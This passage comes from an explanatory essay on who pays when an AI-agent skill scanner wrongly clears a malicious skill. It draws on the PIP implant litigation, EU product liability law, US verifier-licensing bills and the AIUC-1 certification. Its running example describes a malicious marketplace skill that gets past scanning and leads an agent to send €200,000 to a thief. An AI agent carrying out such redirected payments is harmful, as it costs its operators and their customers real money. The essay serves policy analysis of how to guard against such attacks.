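French law allows fairly broad compensation for financial losses. The Aix court ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate PIP's distributors as well as patients, but a May 2023 ruling reopened the question of which period it must pay for. German negligence law mainly covers injury and property damage, so it is less likely to cover a purely financial loss, such as a bank transfer to a thief.

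But a German rule about experts might help. An expert can be liable to people who rely on an opinion if it was commissioned to win their trust and the expert could see that they would base a financial decision on it. PIP's patients could not use this rule because the CE mark is a legal requirement for selling the product, and the court did not regard it as a special seal of quality. A "clean" badge on a marketplace exists largely to persuade people to install the skill, so the importer might have a better argument than the patients did. It would still have to show that the scan was careless.

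The marketplace's terms will probably exclude or limit its liability. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's content is generally not liable for it until it learns that the content is illegal. That could protect the marketplace from liability for listing the skill, but less clearly for the "clean" label, which it wrote itself. If the marketplace had ignored earlier complaints about the skill, it would lose much of this protection.

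The importer, as the agent's operator, is the retailer's easiest target. It accepted money to pay a supplier and has not paid, which is probably a breach of contract whether or not it was careless. The scanner's verdict does not change what the importer promised. The importer could make better use of the verdict in defending against a negligence claim, but the retailer could answer that nobody should let an agent send €200,000 through a newly installed skill without a person checking the account number. OpenClaw's own warning that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe would support the retailer.

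The importer could bring a claim against the agent's developer, arguing that the agent was badly designed, for example because it let a new skill change payment details without asking anyone. The developer would cite its contract and any settings the importer had changed. If the importer had switched off a confirmation step, its claim would be much weaker.

The importer therefore repays the retailer and tries to recover the money from the others. Suppose it pays €500 a month for the agent and €100 a month for its own subscription to the scanner, and both contracts cap liability at a year's fees. Even if it wins both claims, it recovers at most €7,200, or 3.6% of the loss. To recover more, it must catch the thief, prove gross negligence or have suitable insurance.

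### What the Product Liability Directive leaves out

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The manufacturer of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if nobody was careless, and no contract can exclude this liability. The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

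None of this helps the retailer or the importer. Only individuals can claim under the directive, apart from those who take over a victim's claim, such as an insurer. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not property used only for work or data used for work. It also excludes purely financial losses, so it would not cover the theft of the €200,000 even if the money had belonged to a private customer.

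It would cover some other harms from the same skill. If the skill deleted a private user's family photographs, that person could claim for the data, but a wedding photographer who lost a client archive could not. If an agent controlled a home heating system and a defect in its software caused a fire, people in the house could claim for burns and ruined furniture.

A verifier can fall under the directive if it supplies software that is itself defective. A scanning service may also count as a component of the agent if the agent cannot perform one of its functions without it. A company that only gives an opinion, as TÜV Rheinland did, is not a manufacturer, and information alone is not a product. Software that volunteers develop and share outside commercial activity is also exempt, which would exclude many free skills.

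Victims of most thefts by business agents will therefore have to rely on contracts and national negligence law. The directive could still make agent developers more careful, because those whose agents serve both homes and businesses will want to avoid claims from private users. But it gives the provider of a scanner used only by companies little reason to improve the scanner.

### How liability could change a verifier's incentives

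The German judges' point about incentives applies strongly to skill scanners, as a rough calculation from the ClawHub figures illustrates. About nine in every 10,000 skills that VirusTotal did not flag there were malicious. Suppose each of these led to one theft of €200,000. A verifier that had to pay in full would owe an average of €180 per cleared skill (0.0009 × €200,000). If its liability were capped at €1,200 per theft, it would owe an average of €1.08. A more thorough check that cost €20 per skill and caught all the malicious ones would save money for the verifier with full liability, but would cost the one with capped liability far more than it saved.

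Full liability has drawbacks too. The provider of a free scanner could not afford it and might close, leaving users with no check. The provider of a paid scanner might protect itself by flagging everything slightly unusual, which would give operators more false alarms to ignore. A sensible law might make verifiers liable only for careless mistakes and cap damages well above a year's fees, so that an honest provider could still afford to operate.

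### Licensed verifiers

Some American proposals would use the law to create a market for verifiers. They mostly concern developers of the most advanced AI models, but they raise the same question of who pays when a verifier is wrong. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the common design. The state sets safety outcomes and licenses "independent verification organisations", which compete to certify developers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and the non-profit Fathom has promoted a version as model legislation. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than a government agency does and can update their standards faster.

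The proposals differ in how much protection a certificate gives the developer:

| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Shield developers from tort claims if they met an accredited body's standards | Failed in the 2026 session |
| Connecticut's AI law | Let the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it | Enacted in spring 2026, as a pilot lasting several years |
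| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| Virginia | Have a state commission study the model | Study ordered |

A full shield from tort liability would be risky. If a certified developer's system caused harm, the victim could not sue the developer in tort and might have no claim against the verifier either. A wrongly issued certificate would then leave victims worse off than no certificate. Connecticut's approach is safer because the court can treat a certificate as evidence of care and still hear evidence that the developer was careless. A legislature that wanted a full shield could require the verifier to pay the claims it covers.

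AI Frontiers' main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers, so competition among verifiers might lower standards. PIP also chose its certifier, although the courts found carelessness rather than favouritism. The Delve allegations, if true, would show more clearly what can happen when clients want a certificate quickly.

Licensing could limit this problem if the state withdrew licences from lax verifiers. But a regulator would need to find out which verifiers were lax, and TÜV Rheinland kept its status as a notified body throughout PIP's fraud. The state could also assign verifiers to developers at random, with fees set in advance. That would remove the reward for leniency, although a developer might get a verifier that knew little about its type of system.

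### Insurance and AIUC-1

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses money on claims, so it has a reason to examine that risk carefully and charge dangerous developers more. The insurer could also pay victims if the developer went bankrupt.

The PIP case shows that compulsory insurance needs careful wording. The directive required notified bodies to have liability insurance, but the EU court held that this gave patients no right to compensation. PIP's own policy, with the insurer Allianz, covered only a particular territory. *Das allgemeine Verbot der Diskriminierung aus Gründen der Staatsangehörigkeit* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020) held that a victim could not use the EU's general ban on nationality discrimination to challenge that limit. An agent can cause losses in a dozen countries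 in an afternoon, so a policy that covers only one of them could leave most victims without compensation.

The size of the possible losses is another difficulty. If all of the estimated 400,000 PIP victims received the €16,555 average from the 2023 awards, the bill would be about €6.6 billion. Insurers cope best with losses that happen separately, such as house fires in different towns, but one false clearance can harm every user of a skill on the same day. The security firm AIR counted 26,000 agents with its harmless decoy skill. If the skill had stolen €10,000 each from the owners of one in ten of them, the losses would have been €26 million. Insurers would probably respond with low coverage limits or exclusions, as they do for other risks that affect many customers at once.

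AIUC-1, the certification standard for AI agents, already links certification to insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the standard in 2025. Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. AIUC also accredits the auditors who collect evidence and write the reports, and the company seeking the certificate chooses among them.

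Zeltser cites another commentator, Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser sees the closest precedent in the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives AIUC the opposite incentive, because it would lose money if certified agents caused losses.

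Their argument is sound but limited. Neither TÜV Rheinland nor a typical skill scanner has such a direct stake in being right, but the strength of AIUC's incentive depends on how much of each loss it bears. If AIUC passed most of the risk to other insurers and kept the certification fees, its position would be closer to a rating agency's. The incentive also applies only to losses that the policy pays for, so AIUC could set strict standards for those and lax ones for harm to people who have no claim.

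The certificate can also be narrower than a buyer assumes. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. A buyer could repeat the mistake of taking PIP's certified quality system as proof of what was in the implants. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which versions the auditors examined and to request AIUC's latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

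The importer should also ask to see the developer's insurance policy. Liability insurance normally covers losses for which the insured company is legally responsible, so if the agent's developer has capped its liability at €6,000, its insurer may owe the importer no more than that, even if the policy's limit is higher. The importer could negotiate a higher cap backed by the developer's policy, or buy its own insurance against fraudulent payments after checking that it covers payments made by an AI agent.
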